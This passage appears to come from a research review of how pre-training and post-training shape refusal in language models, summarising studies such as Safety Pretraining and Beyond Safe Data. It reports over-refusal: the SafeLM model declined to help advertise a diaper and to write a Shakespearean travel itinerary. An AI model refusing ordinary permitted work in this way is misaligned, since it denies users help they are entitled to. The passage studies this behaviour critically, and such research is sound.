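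Kim and Kim got similar results without changing any weights. They put five example exchanges in the prompt, two of which showed a safe reply to a harmful request. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B then complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. When the safe examples gave only reasons, Llama still answered more than 80% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, so it wasn't refusing everything.

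The examples show the model what to do, so this doesn't measure how often a base model refuses without examples. But it shows that these two models could apply a refusal pattern selectively after seeing it twice. If two examples in a prompt can do nearly as much as 256 in training, a small amount of fine-tuning probably makes an already available behaviour the default.

### Putting refusals into pre-training

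Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took the opposite approach and added refusals before any chat training. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then had a language model turn each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue for a dataset called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, a user asks for something harmful, and an assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. To vary the dialogues, the researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

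RefuseWeb was only one of several changes. The researchers also rewrote the less harmful pages to explain the risks, turned the refusal dialogues into educational articles about ethics, and inserted a special warning token into harmful text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, on this data and a comparison model on the original web data.

Maini and colleagues tested the base models by having them complete the beginnings of harmful texts. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and the safety-trained one 11%. Pre-training data can therefore make a model much less likely to produce harmful completions before any chat training. But a completion can be harmless without being a refusal, so the 33-point difference isn't a difference in refusal rates. It is also the combined effect of all the changes to the training.

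The researchers added the changes one at a time to separate their effects. They tested the resulting models after chat training with safety examples and then further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

| Pre-training data | Harmful answers after later training |
|---|---|
| Original web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
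| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Ethics articles added | 20.0% |

The refusal dialogues reduced harmful answers by 8.5 points and the ethics articles by another 5.1. Maini and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the articles brought the largest gain. Each step builds on the ones before it, so the refusal dialogues might have had a larger or smaller effect on their own.

The second row of the table is relevant to Lawrence Chan's suggestion that filtering made Gemma 2's base model refuse. In that row, keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never learned to respond to harmful material.

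*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in base models. The researchers trained models on safe text first and added the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and those that got the added data after 20% or 60% were the safest.

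Starting earlier also made safe and harmful text easier to distinguish using the last layer's activations. So here too, the models that represented the difference most clearly weren't the ones that behaved most safely, at least with ordinary sampling. However, models that started earlier were also trained on more of the new data in total, so timing may not be the only cause.

These results make it less likely that filtering alone would produce refusals, but they don't rule it out for Gemma. Google's filter may have removed much less, leaving discussions of harmful subjects in the data. A model trained on that data could still learn how people respond to dangerous requests while seeing fewer examples of someone helping.

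### Safety verdicts in the training text

A base model can also learn to stop itself partway through a harmful text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided each pre-training document into short segments and used a safety classifier to label each one. After a safe segment, they inserted the word "Safe" between special markers. After an unsafe one, they inserted "Unsafe" with the type of harm, followed by a token that ends the text. They call these inserted labels safety reflections.

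They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the reflections. On the completion test from *Safety Pretraining*, the ordinary base model produced harmful text in 9.89% of cases and the one trained with reflections in 2.92%. When each reflection also included a short hint about the content of the next segment, the rate fell to 1.01%.

Whether this counts as refusal is debatable. A model trained this way doesn't need to apologize or object. In examples from the later chat version, it begins to answer a harmful request, labels its own words unsafe and stops. The behaviour resembles a refusal, but the mechanism could be quite different from one that makes a model open with "I'm sorry".

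The ordinary base models in the two studies also had very different rates on this test, 9.89% and 44%. The studies used different amounts of training data and may have judged the answers differently, so only comparisons within each study show what the added data did.

After chat training, Li and colleagues started harmful answers for their models and measured how often the models went on to comply. With ordinary chat training, the rate was 64.2% for the model pre-trained without reflections and 65.5% for the one pre-trained with them. Adding reflections only to the chat data lowered it to 17.7%, and adding them at both stages lowered it to 7.5%. The habit from pre-training therefore helped only if chat training continued it, so a behaviour can be clearly present in a base model and still make no measurable difference to the chat model.

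Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM for over-refusal, using 300 everyday instructions. It was helpful on 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model and 96.0% for the one with reflections. SafeLM refused to help advertise a diaper and to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, the latter on the grounds that the style was inappropriate for such a trip.

Maini and colleagues hadn't found this problem in their own test, which used harmless requests on sensitive topics. The models that Li and colleagues compared also differed in their chat training, so the over-refusal may not come from RefuseWeb. Still, the examples show that a low rate of harmful answers is poor evidence that a model has learned when to refuse.

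### A difference that appears only later

Pre-training can also affect refusal in ways that don't show up in a count of refusals after SFT. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint and pre-trained each on another 500 million tokens. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. The other four each got one of the following: filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational material, or writing about values and the behaviour of AI models. All six then had the same SFT and preference optimization.

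After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. The preference data then reduced refusals in all of them. Averaged over three test sets, the drop was 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The other four did little or no better than the web-text copy.

Safety text reduced the loss of refusals only if it came last in pre-training. The effect also appeared in a Pythia model and with reinforcement learning on a mathematics task. It almost disappeared when the extra text was a tiny fraction of the training before it, so it may be much smaller in commercial base models trained on trillions of tokens.

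SFT can hide differences that pre-training left between two base models, because it makes both refuse at nearly the same rate. The same training stage can also affect refusal differently from one study to another. Preference optimization lowered refusals in this study, whereas Orgad and colleagues found more refusals and warnings after that stage in OLMo 3.

### What remains unknown about Qwen and Gemma

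These experiments show that pre-training can install refusal, and that post-training can create a working refusal direction in a model where the usual test had found none. They do not show which of these happened in Qwen 1.5 0.5B or Gemma 2 9B.

The base version of OLMo 2 1B rarely refused harmful requests, whereas the Qwen and Gemma base models together refused about half of them. Removing the chat versions' refusal directions from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly stopped these refusals. SFT could have created a refusal direction in OLMo and strengthened an existing one in Qwen. Du and colleagues found weak forward transfer in Gemma, which is compatible with either explanation.

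In the pre-training studies, Maini and colleagues deliberately wrote refusals into the data, and Li and colleagues inserted explicit verdicts. The reports on Qwen and Gemma 2 don't show that Alibaba or Google did anything similar, so these studies may not explain refusal in those base models.

Only Alibaba and Google could repeat their own pre-training without refusals in the data. Other researchers could run a similar experiment by training two base models on open data, one with refusals and one without. They would then give both models the same chat training and test forward and backward transfer between each base model and its chat version. If backward transfer worked only for the base model trained on refusals, the shared mechanism in Qwen would look more like a product of its training data. If it worked for both, text without refusals would be enough to produce the mechanism.
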